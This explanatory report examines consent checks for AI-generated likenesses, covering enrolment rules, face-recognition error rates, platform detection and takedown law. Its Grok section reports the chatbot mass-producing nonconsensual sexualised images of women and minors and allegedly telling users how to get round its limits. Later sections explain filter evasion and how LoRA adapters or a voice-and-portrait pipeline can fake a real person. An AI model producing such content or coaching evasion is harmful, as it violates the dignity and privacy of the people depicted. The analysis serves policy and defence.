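| Allow only enrolled faces | Refused unless all five people have enrolled | Refused |
| Accept attestation | Allowed once the user ticks the box | Allowed once the requester ticks it falsely |
| Allow any face but restrict the content | Allowed | Refused if the filter recognises the request or picture as sexual |

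Blocking every realistic face is the easiest rule to enforce, because software only has to find a face, not identify the person. OpenAI once used this rule for DALL-E. The rule gives people who are not famous, such as a colleague, the most protection, but it rules out nearly everything people want to do with family photographs.

Allowing only enrolled faces, as Sora did at launch, protects the colleague unless the requester fakes her enrolment or tricks her into it. But the birthday clip would require four adults and a toddler to enrol. If each adult has a 90% chance of completing enrolment, all four will succeed about 66% of the time (0.9^4). The toddler couldn't enrol on a service that accepts only adults, such as Google's.

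Attestation can't distinguish between the two requests. Of the four rules, only restricting the content allows the birthday clip and refuses the picture of the colleague. But it works only when the harm is visible in the output, so the video of her announcing her resignation would probably pass.

When OpenAI opened Sora to photos of friends and relatives, it combined attestation with content restrictions. A service could also let an unenrolled face move but not speak, which would allow the birthday clip and stop the resignation video. Software can detect speech much more reliably than it can judge whether the words would hurt someone. The service would still need its other content rules, because the requester could add a voice with another tool or make a silent clip of the colleague taking money from a till.

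### Recognising everyone

A service could instead try to extend its gallery until it includes the colleague and everybody else. Suppose the gallery holds 100 million people and the false match rate is one in a million. The expected number of false matches for each upload is the product of the two:

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100

If the colleague is in the gallery and the software finds her, it also returns about 100 other people as candidates. The service could ask every candidate for permission, but at a million uploads a day it would send about 100 million requests to the wrong people, or one a day for every person in the gallery.

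Cutting the expected number of false matches to 0.01 would require a false match rate of one in ten billion, and a threshold that strict would miss many more correct matches. The service could look only at the highest score, which usually belongs to the right person if she is registered and the photograph is good. If she isn't registered, the highest score belongs to a stranger or perhaps her sister.

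Even perfect face recognition would leave a serious privacy problem. To protect people from synthetic pictures, someone would have to run a biometric register of the population, with contact details for requesting consent. People who object to face recognition would have to accept it to get any protection. Every upload would also become a search, so the operator would learn who appears in whose photographs. A stalker could upload a picture of a woman he saw on a train, and any reply that named her would help him find her.

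Enrolment avoids the need for such a register, because the service compares only two faces.

### People with no entry

A smaller, voluntary register of people who object to synthetic likenesses would produce fewer false matches, but it would protect only those who join, and people who have never heard of it won't. If 5% of people register and the software recognises them 95% of the time, the register protects 4.75% of people.

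A rule that blocks a real person's face unless someone shows consent protects people who are not famous without requiring them to do anything, because the service treats a missing record as a refusal. A service that keeps a database can give the same protection if it refuses by default. For example, the consent registry that Hutiri and colleagues propose refuses when it finds no entry for a named person.

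A missed match also harms different people under the two defaults. If the software fails to recognise the colleague, a service that relies on a register of objections will generate her likeness even if she has objected. A service that requires consent would instead refuse a video she had approved, and she could try again with a better picture. False matches are the more dangerous error for a consent check, but they are much rarer in a single comparison than in a search of millions of faces.

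### Grok's edits of real people's photographs

xAI's Grok shows what can happen when a service accepts any face and relies on weak content restrictions. (The company has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.) People could use Grok inside X, through a public account that replied to posts, or through a separate app and website. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the public account began editing pictures in spring 2025, and that a new model in July preserved the original person's face better. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other users. A requester no longer had to save a woman's photograph before altering it.

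Virginia alleges in a lawsuit that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The instructions also allegedly told Grok that words such as "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean someone was under age.

Use of Grok to make images rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. There are two other large measurements, one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and one by the research group AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

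| Who measured | Images examined | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% of posts were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

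The Center's estimate is higher than that of Conger and colleagues partly because it includes men and children. The Center's figure also doesn't separate edited photographs of real people from pictures that Grok generated from text, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so it is not a count of real people's photographs. But a smaller study suggests that many of the images were edited photographs of real people. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported.

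The estimate for children is less precise because it is extrapolated from 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Center used an AI model to sort the images, but people checked every picture of a child, according to Red Hot Cyber. AI Forensics got a higher figure, 2%, partly because it relied on another AI model to judge age and didn't limit its count to sexualised pictures.

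Many of the people in these pictures weren't famous. Conger and colleagues found influencers, musicians and actresses, but also women who appeared to be everyday users of X. Some requesters replied to women's self-portraits by asking Grok to remove the women's outer clothing. Demand for such pictures also went beyond Grok. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes.

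For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A good filter would have blocked most of Grok's output, but at the 98.4% blocking rate OpenAI reported for Sora, about 48,000 of 3 million sexualised pictures would still get through. The tests aren't directly comparable, but even a good filter can leave thousands of people unprotected when so many users are trying to misuse a service.

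### Whether the restrictions held

On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, but Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable." About a week later, X announced that the account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X promised to stop "undressing" images of real people only where this was illegal.

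Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Content rules often have this weakness because users look for the nearest thing the rule allows. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes made on the app or website, so published counts leave out an unknown number.

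The measures had some effect. By 13 and 14 January, close to 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal attire, down from over half. X was only then announcing its clothing rule, so most of the fall was probably due to the limit to paying users or to changes X hadn't announced.

Later evidence is mixed. In June, the Canadian regulator acknowledged that the companies had added several layers of safeguards but found that they hadn't shown these were effective. The same month, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on Grok's platform. Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok can still make such images and tells users how to get around its limits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*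 (2026). No court has yet tested those claims. The company says it promptly tightened its protections, and that it closes accounts or notifies the police when people try to get around them.

### What regulators have done

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. Other authorities opened investigations, and progress has been slow:

- **Canada.** The privacy commissioner found in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that he had recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were in place. The companies promised quarterly reports and outside audits, but the commissioner has no power to issue orders, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).
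- **United Kingdom.** The communications regulator opened a case on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed it as open on 14 October, with no provisional decision. Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
- **European Union.** The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. It was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, pointed out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.
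- **United States.** California announced an investigation in January. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under consumer protection laws, and Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation.

The EU has also banned AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Providers need adequate technical safeguards before they put a system on the market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

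Most companies will probably refuse all such content because they would struggle to prove explicit consent for each picture. Under Faisal's wording, though, a picture that puts the colleague in a bikini may fall outside the ban, and the resignation video certainly does. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too soon to judge enforcement.

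### Schools and small creators

Red Hot Cyber reports that users had Grok alter ordinary school photographs of female students to show them in bikinis. We can't tell how often this happens from counts of Grok's public posts, because pupils can make a picture in an app and share it in a private chat.

Attestation is especially weak in schools. The requester may be 14, and a promise that a classmate has consented means little when neither is an adult. A filter on sexual content helps regardless of who is asking, but it wouldn't stop a video in which a pupil appears to insult a friend. Allowing only the likenesses of enrolled adults would stop both kinds of content.

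Online creators have a different problem, because companies can profit from using their faces. Emily Schuman, a lifestyle blogger, has over 500,000 Instagram followers, but few lists of public figures would include her. In September 2026 she found that an old selfie taken in her car had become an advertisement for a weight-loss drug, according to SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026), which draws on The Guardian's reporting. Other fakes showed her promoting cosmetics and blood tests. Her followers noticed first, and the drug advertisement was removed only after weeks of complaints.

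A doctor had a similar experience in July. *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice* (Talker News, 2026) reports her claim that an account took dozens of her videos and used AI to give her an American accent to sell hair products. Most of the footage was presumably genuine, so a service that checked only for generated faces might have missed it. *AI Is Put On Blast For Stealing Creators' Faces, Businesses Could Suffer* (Michelle, 2026) describes the threat to creators' income and reputations.

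Nobody seems to have a good estimate of these losses. SmarterArticles shows that the $3.7 billion widely quoted as deepfake losses for 2026 actually covers January 2020 to June 2026. Most of the social media losses in that total come from scams with fake celebrities, so it is little help in estimating losses for people like Schuman. Advertisements offer an extra chance to check consent, because a platform can ask the advertiser for a person's agreement before accepting money to show that person endorsing a product.

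### People who cannot enrol

A service that accepts only enrolled adults protects children well but refuses harmless family clips. If it makes an exception for parents, it needs evidence that the uploader is the child's parent, and separated parents may disagree about whether to consent. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 describes classifiers that looked for possible minors in uploads and applied tighter content limits when they found one. Such software has to estimate age from a face, so it will treat some 17-year-olds as adults. Applying the tighter limits to anyone who looks under 25 would catch most of those 17-year-olds but also restrict many young adults.

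Suppose the colleague enrols and uploads a picture from an office party, with four people behind her who have not consented. The service could blur them, keep them still or replace them with invented faces. It shouldn't let the requester decide who counts as a bystander, or use face size to decide, because the requester can change that by cropping the picture. It would be safer to animate only faces that match an enrolled person.

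A man who wants to see his late mother smile again in an old photograph can't ask her to enrol, and she may have no organised estate to act for her. But if the service makes an exception for the dead, a dishonest requester can claim that a living colleague has died. A death certificate gives a name but doesn't show a face, so a reviewer would also need a document that links the two, such as an old passport. Few companies would pay for that review to animate one photograph. A cheaper compromise is to accept a relative's word but allow only gentle, silent clips, which limits the harm if the requester is lying.

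**People without a phone, document or account.** Services that block a person's likeness until he consents protect an elderly man with no smartphone, but he can't easily approve a video for his grandchildren. If he enrols through his daughter's account, she could keep using his likeness after he changes his mind. A service could prevent this by tying his permission to his face and letting him withdraw it by passing a liveness check on any phone. He wouldn't need an account or a passport, but he would still have to borrow a phone or visit a library or shop that offered the check.

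## Finding and removing likenesses after publication

Suppose the requester makes the resignation video anyway and posts it on YouTube at nine on Monday morning. Nobody asked for the colleague's consent, so now she has to get it removed.

Before a person can have a fake video of herself removed, she has to learn that it exists. Few people search for fakes of themselves, so she will probably hear about it from someone who has already watched it, such as a client. Even if she did search public uploads, she would miss a file shared only in a private chat.

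Next she has to show that she is the woman in the video. YouTube accepts privacy complaints about realistic AI depictions, including voices, from people who haven't enrolled in anything, according to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026* (2026). But a platform can't believe every complainant, because anyone could then get a genuine video removed by claiming to be the person in it. An impostor could make the same false claim before generation to get a video made.

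A moderator then has to decide whether an exception applies. The requester may call the video an office joke, and YouTube makes allowances for parody and satire. The moderator doesn't know whether the colleague really resigned, so a clip that could make her lose a client may look harmless.

If the moderator agrees with her, YouTube takes the video down. But anyone who saved a copy can upload it again under another title, or post it on TikTok, where she has to start over with a new form.

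### Matching a file and recognising a face

Re-uploads are the easiest part to automate because the platform already has the file it wants to block. It can hash that file and compare the result with the hash of every new upload. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly.

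One simple kind shrinks a picture to a small grey grid and records whether each pixel is brighter than the one to its left. Take a row of nine pixels with these brightness values:

40, 52, 50, 61, 90, 85, 70, 72, 30

The second pixel is brighter than the first, which gives a 1, and the third is darker than the second, which gives a 0. The whole row becomes 10110010. If someone compresses the picture and the values shift to 43, 54, 54, 64, 92, 88, 73, 73, 33, the row becomes 10110000, which still matches the original in seven of eight bits.

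Eight such rows make a 64-bit hash. A platform might treat two pictures as the same if at most 10 bits differ. Two random 64-bit strings come that close about once in 100 million comparisons. Real pictures have more in common than random strings, so false matches are more frequent, but they are still rare enough for searching many uploads. For a video, the software can hash a series of frames.

Hash matching can't find a new fake. If the requester generates a second clip of the colleague in a different room, its hashes won't match those of the first. Only face recognition, which compares embeddings, can connect the two.

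| New upload | Exact hash | Perceptual hash | Face recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same file | Finds it | Finds it | Usually finds it |
| The same clip, compressed again | Misses it | Usually finds it | Usually finds it |
| The same clip, mirrored or heavily cropped | Misses it | Often misses it | Usually finds it |
| A new fake of the colleague | Misses it | Misses it | Usually finds it |
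| A genuine video of the colleague | Ignores it | Ignores it | Finds it, though it isn't a fake |

The last row shows the drawback of the more powerful method. When a hash matches, a moderator has already judged the clip, so the platform can block it again with little further review. A face match shows only that somebody who looks like the colleague is in the video, so someone still has to work out whether the video is synthetic, whether she agreed to it, and whether it is satire.

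Hashing also helps protect privacy. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults hash an intimate picture on their own phone and send only the hash to participating platforms. A victim can do this before anybody posts the picture, but only if she has a copy, and she usually doesn't have a copy of a deepfake until it is online.

### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube built its likeness detection tool with the talent agency CAA. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes how YouTube opened the tool in stages. It started with creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025, then added a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026 and entertainers with agents in April. In May it opened the tool to all creators aged 18 or over, though the tool is still experimental and unavailable in some countries. Android Authority reports that there are effectively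 no strict requirements for who counts as a creator, so the colleague could probably qualify by opening a channel, even if she never posts anything.

To enrol, she agrees to a biometric search and submits a government photo ID and a short selfie video. YouTube says verification can take up to five days and can fail if the name on her Google payments profile doesn't match her ID. This process requires stronger evidence of identity than anything Google describes for making an avatar. The stricter check makes sense for removals, where a false identity would let someone censor other people's videos, but if the aim is to prevent fakes, making an avatar would seem to need the stricter check.

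YouTube makes a template of the colleague's face from the selfie video and images from any videos she has uploaded. It then searches each newly uploaded video once for the faces of enrolled people, but doesn't search older videos. If she enrols on Tuesday because of a video uploaded on Monday, the tool won't find that video, and she still needs the ordinary complaint form. Enrolment helps with later fakes, but it helps with the first one only if the person expected trouble and enrolled beforehand. The people who do so are mostly already well known.

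The scan covers everyone who appears in an upload, including children. YouTube says it immediately discards data for faces that don't match an enrolled person, and that it can't identify anyone else because its gallery contains only volunteers.

The tool puts each matching video in a review queue. The enrolled person can request removal on privacy grounds, or on copyright grounds if the video reuses her own footage, or she can archive the match and leave the video up. A moderator handling a privacy request may see a screenshot from the selfie video, which helps confirm that the complainant is the person shown. YouTube says in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that "detection does not guarantee removal."

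Some matches will be wrong, and the number of wrong matches grows with the number of uploads. If 10 million new faces appeared in uploads every day (an invented figure) and the false match rate were one in a million, each enrolled person would find about 10 strangers a day in her queue. At one in 100 million, she would find about three a month. The queue also contains correct matches that aren't fakes, such as clips of a creator's real videos on other people's channels. YouTube says it can't remove genuine footage under its privacy rules.

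### Claims that block a video

Since August 2026, the person shown in a video or their representative can also file a likeness claim, which can block the video entirely. The uploader sees both names. The claim does not add a strike to the channel. Labelling the video as AI-generated does not protect it from a claim.

An uploader can dispute a claim on four grounds, which Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists:

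- The person gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody or satire, or serves the public interest.
- The video is real and nobody altered it with AI.
- The person doesn't appear in the video.

The third ground matters when someone wants embarrassing footage removed. A politician could claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake, and the uploader needs a way to dispute that claim.

The first ground depends on consent, which the generator should have checked before making the video. YouTube wants documented, verified permission, so a ticked box shouldn't be enough. If the colleague had enrolled with a generator and approved the script, the service's record would settle the dispute quickly in the uploader's favour. Without such a record, a moderator has to decide whose account to believe. Good consent checks would therefore improve removal too, including for people who face a mistaken claim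 over a video they had permission to make.

Rijo points out that YouTube's announcement gave no time limit for reviewing disputes and no figure for how many succeed. There is almost as little published evidence on the rest of the system. YouTube said in March 2026 that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). That could mean that harmful fakes are rare, that most matches are genuine clips or harmless fan videos, or that the tool misses a lot. To tell these apart, YouTube would have to publish the number of matches, requests and removals, along with an estimate of the fakes it failed to find. It doesn't seem to have published any of them.

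### Adding voices

For its first year, YouTube's likeness detection tool searched only for faces. In September 2026, YouTube announced that it would add speaking voices. Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, puts the launch later that year. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes voice as an additional layer meant to make matches more accurate.

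Adding a voice comparison can cut the number of strangers in the queue. If it wrongly accepts one stranger in 100, and its mistakes are independent of the face comparison's, requiring both to match would cut 10 false matches a day to one every 10 days. But it would also miss some fakes. A video with the colleague's face and a stock voice would fail the voice comparison, and a clip of her cloned voice over a picture of a sunset would have no face to match. It would probably be better to use the voice comparison to raise or lower a match's place in the queue than to require both to match.

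On 4 December 2026, YouTube began rolling out a separate tool that searches for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The artist can request removal or leave the song up. The tool is for artists and their representatives, so the colleague, whose voice the requester took from a voicemail greeting, can't use it. She can still file an ordinary complaint about a voice if she finds out about the clip.

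### TikTok's tools

TikTok began testing a likeness detection tool with some American creators in July 2026. Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes* describes a live selfie scan and an identity document check, both run by the verification company Jumio. TikTok then searches new uploads for the creator's face and shows the creator possible matches to report. A spokesperson said TikTok doesn't keep the documents. The company didn't say how many creators were taking part.

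On 20 November TikTok announced the global launch of a tool that helps public figures detect deepfakes. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) reports that the tool is for politicians and accounts with many followers, a narrower group than YouTube's, and that TikTok is rolling it out gradually ahead of European elections in 2027. People who qualify verify themselves through a certified outside service, receive notices about suspicious videos or accounts, and report them to TikTok's safety staff (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026). As on YouTube, a match produces a notice, and a reviewer decides whether to remove the content.

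The colleague doesn't qualify for the tool that public figures can use to find violations, but TikTok's rules do cover her. As of 2024, TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* prohibited AI content showing private adults without their permission, a broader protection than it gave public figures.

TikTok also launched a free checker that anyone can use without an account. It looks in an uploaded file for invisible watermarks and other data that ByteDance apps such as CapCut and Dreamina add. A positive result would help the colleague prove that the video is synthetic and identify which company to contact. She could conclude very little from a negative result, because the checker recognises only ByteDance's tools.

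### The Take It Down Act

Neither platform's published rules set a deadline for dealing with the resignation video. In the US, the Take It Down Act gives platforms a legal deadline for removing intimate pictures and videos, including AI-made ones, published without the consent of the person shown. President Trump signed the act in May 2025, and its rules for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026.

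To have a picture removed, the person shown, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed request that identifies and locates the picture, states in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, which suggests hash matching. If the person who generated the picture makes a new sexual picture of her, she needs to send a new request.

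The duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, but not to email or internet access providers. A separate part of the law makes it a crime to knowingly publish such pictures, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Publishing an AI-made picture is a crime under this part only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real one.

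The law covers only "intimate" depictions, meaning those that show nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made would fall outside it, as the resignation video plainly does. A fake in which the colleague takes money from a till or insults a customer could do her more lasting damage than some of the pictures the law covers, yet there would be no federal deadline for its removal.

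The FTC enforces the duty in the same way as a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. The duty has applied to platforms for little more than six months, and it is unclear whether the FTC has penalised any of them for missing the deadline.

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the Take It Down Act's removal process before the law passed, mainly because they worried about false claims. A platform risks a large penalty for leaving up an unlawful picture but faces no liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid, and wrongly leaving the picture up would certainly bring a $50,000 penalty. Leaving it up then has an expected cost of $500, while removing it costs almost nothing, so the platform will tend to remove it. American copyright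 law has a similar notice system, but it includes two protections that the Act's removal process lacks: uploaders can send a counter-notice, and people are liable for knowingly false claims.

Someone could abuse takedown requests to remove legal pornography, news photographs or a critic's post, and a small website has few staff to examine requests within two days. Platforms could deter abuse by demanding a passport, as YouTube does for likeness detection, but many victims would then have to send identity documents to a pornography site to get their pictures removed. A better remedy would be a counter-notice with a quick human review, plus a penalty for people who lie. The picture could stay down during the review, since removing a lawful post for a few days does much less harm than leaving a victim's picture up.

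### Wider rights over a likeness

Only a broader law would cover the resignation video. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, by Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), counts 71 new laws, policies and proposals on harmful online information worldwide in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. They find that new measures increasingly target specific harms, such as deepfakes and intimate images, and place more responsibility on platforms.

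American states recognise a right of publicity, but it mainly stops people from using someone's name, face or voice commercially without permission. It therefore protects an actor whose face appears in an advert better than a colleague whose faked resignation has no commercial purpose. States are adding laws specifically against AI impersonation, according to *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 article from the law firm Wiley Rein, so the colleague's legal position depends on where she lives.

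The NO FAKES bill would instead give everyone, famous or not, a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their face and voice. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced this version in April 2025. Platforms would have to remove a replica after a valid notice and use digital fingerprints to block re-uploads of the same file. The bill makes exceptions for news, documentary, satire and parody, and unlike the Take It Down Act, it makes people liable for knowingly false notices. It would also apply to products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. That provision probably wouldn't cover general video generators, so the bill gives the companies that make them little reason to check consent in advance.

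YouTube, OpenAI and SAG-AFTRA support the bill. Rijo still described it as a bill in November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Denmark's government has taken a similar approach through copyright law. Its 2025 proposal would prohibit publicly sharing a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance or voice without their consent. The protection would last for 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The resignation video would be covered, since the proposal doesn't require nudity or a commercial purpose. But the ban applies only once the video is shared publicly, so a requester who generates it and keeps it on his laptop wouldn't break the law. The government first planned for the law to take effect in March 2026. *Denmark moves to give people legal control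 over deepfake likenesses* (McConvey, 2026) still described it in October as a step Denmark was taking, so it had apparently not come into force by then, and the wording may have changed.

British performers want something comparable. On 30 November 2026 the actors' union Equity published an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, signed by Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and others. Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, counts more than 6,000 signatories, while Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) gives Equity's figure of more than 5,000 members. The signatories ask for "personality rights" covering a person's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement, for politicians and the public as well as performers.

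British regulators can already act on sexual deepfakes and misuse of personal data, so the letter overstates the problem when it says of digital replicas that "Currently, there are no protections in place." But the UK has no general right over one's own likeness, and the resignation video shows why one might help. The letter also objects to companies training models on artistic works without permission, as The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) reports. That problem needs a different remedy, since a right to object to replicas wouldn't pay anyone for training data. As Inquisitr describes it, the proposed right would let people object to unauthorised replicas, but they would still have to find the replicas first.

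### How much a deletion prevents

Most online videos get the bulk of their attention early. Suppose the resignation video's hourly views halve every 12 hours. The first 12 hours then bring half of all the views it will ever get, the next 12 bring a quarter, the next an eighth, and the next a sixteenth. By the 48th hour the total is 15/16, or about 94%. In general, the share of eventual views that happen within *t* hours, when hourly views halve every *h* hours, is:

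1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If the video would eventually get 10,000 views, deleting it 48 hours after it's posted prevents about 625 of them. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit is a useful benchmark, but it starts when the platform receives a valid request. The colleague heard about her video after 24 hours. If she complained immediately and YouTube took 48 hours to remove it, the video would come down 72 hours after it was posted, when it would already have had more than 98% of its views.

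The result depends heavily on how fast interest fades:

| Hourly views halve every | Seen by hour 24 | Seen by hour 48 | Seen by hour 72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 94% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 12 hours | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 3 days | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| 2 weeks | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The lower rows are for videos that people keep finding through search, where removal prevents most of the exposure. Views of adverts may not decline while somebody keeps paying for them. The fake weight-loss advert that used Emily Schuman's selfie took weeks of complaints to remove, and removing it even a day sooner would have helped. Late removal is also well worth having for an old sexual deepfake that appears whenever an employer searches for a woman's name.

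Automatic matching helps most with repeat uploads. If ten people post the clip again and perceptual hashing blocks 80% of the attempts before anyone can watch, two copies get through and gain new views, and the colleague has to write two complaints instead of ten.

View counts also don't measure how much each view matters. One view by the colleague's manager may matter more than the other 9,999, and the manager probably watched on Monday. Deleting the video on Thursday doesn't tell anyone that it was false, so the colleague has to tell them herself.

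A consent check before generation can stop a video before anyone watches it, and the colleague doesn't have to know that someone tried to make it. The advantage of removal is that a platform can delete the video whichever tool produced it. A generator could also help with removal by storing a hash of every video it makes of her. If she withdrew her permission, it could pass those hashes to platforms, which could block the files without waiting for her to find each one.

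## Open-weight models and services that do not check

Suppose a hosted service refuses to make the resignation video, so the requester downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer. He gets his video whether or not the colleague agreed.

### Where the check sits

On a hosted service, ordinary software handles the requester's photograph and script before they reach the model, and the video after it is generated. One program logs him in, another compares faces or looks up a permission, and another scans the finished video. The model only turns the inputs into pictures or sound. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, but the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can't hold a current record of the colleague's consent, because her consent can change after training ends. Checking it requires a live session with her, or at least an up-to-date record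 of what she agreed to.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights and a program that runs them. The developer may include a filter for sexual pictures, but the user can usually switch it off by editing a line or two of code. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, note that filters make such pictures harder to create with closed models but often fail on open ones for this reason.

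ComfyUI, the workflow program that offers Seedance's verified route, can show hosted and downloaded models on the same screen. If the user adds the Seedance box, ComfyUI requires them to log in and sends the portrait to ByteDance, which runs the model on its own servers and can require a liveness check. A downloaded model runs on the user's own graphics card, so no company receives the portrait.

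### The same model under different rules

Many companies sell access to models they didn't develop. With a closed model such as Seedance, the reseller has to pass each request to the developer. The developer can apply the same check to everyone or treat some customers differently, as xAI seems to do for voice cloning.

Each host of an open-weight model runs its own copy and sets its own rules. One host might refuse all real faces, another might accept a ticked box as confirmation of consent, and a third might not ask at all, although all three copies could produce much the same video.

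The developer keeps some influence over these hosts through its licence. In July 2025 Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, banned their use for sexually explicit content. Civitai, a site where people share image models and generate pictures with them, then removed Stability AI's core models from its hosted generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). A licence can influence a company that has customers and a reputation, but it does very little to restrain a stranger who already has the model file.

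### How an adapter adds a person

With an adapter, an open image model can generate a colleague's face. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new weights to some of its layers.

Each layer contains a large grid of numbers, *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and learns two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*:

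*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 2 × 3,000 × 16 = 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many, so training needs much less memory and the finished file is small.

To train the adapter, the requester collects pictures of the colleague and captions them with an invented word. The software adds random noise to each picture, has the model predict the noise, and adjusts only *A* and *B* to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model generates her face whenever a prompt includes the invented word.

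Hawkins and colleagues report that training an adapter to reproduce a person's likeness can take as few as 20 pictures, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 15 minutes. They took these figures from model descriptions and online tutorials and trained no adapters themselves. Some of the most popular adapters used around 200 pictures. The researchers also say the training is possible on a consumer laptop. That seems optimistic, because few laptops have that much graphics memory, but anybody can rent a suitable machine by the hour.

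### One photograph and a short recording

For many purposes, the requester no longer needs an adapter, because downloadable image models such as Alibaba's can work from reference pictures, as Google's hosted model does.

For talking video, Wu (2026), in *Talking Slide Avatars*, describes a free workflow for teachers who want a presenter on their slides. It uses two open-source projects:

1. The teacher writes a short script.
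2. OpenVoice reads the script aloud. If the teacher supplies a recording of somebody, the software computes an embedding of that voice and changes the speech to resemble it.
3. Ditto-TalkingHead combines the speech with a single portrait and produces a video of the face talking.
4. The teacher puts the video into the slides.

The notebooks run on Google Colab, a service that gives people use of remote computers through a web browser, so the teacher doesn't need a powerful machine. Wu recommends using an authorised voice and a portrait that is either synthetic or of someone who has consented, but the workflow doesn't enforce this and would also accept the colleague's staff photograph and voicemail greeting.

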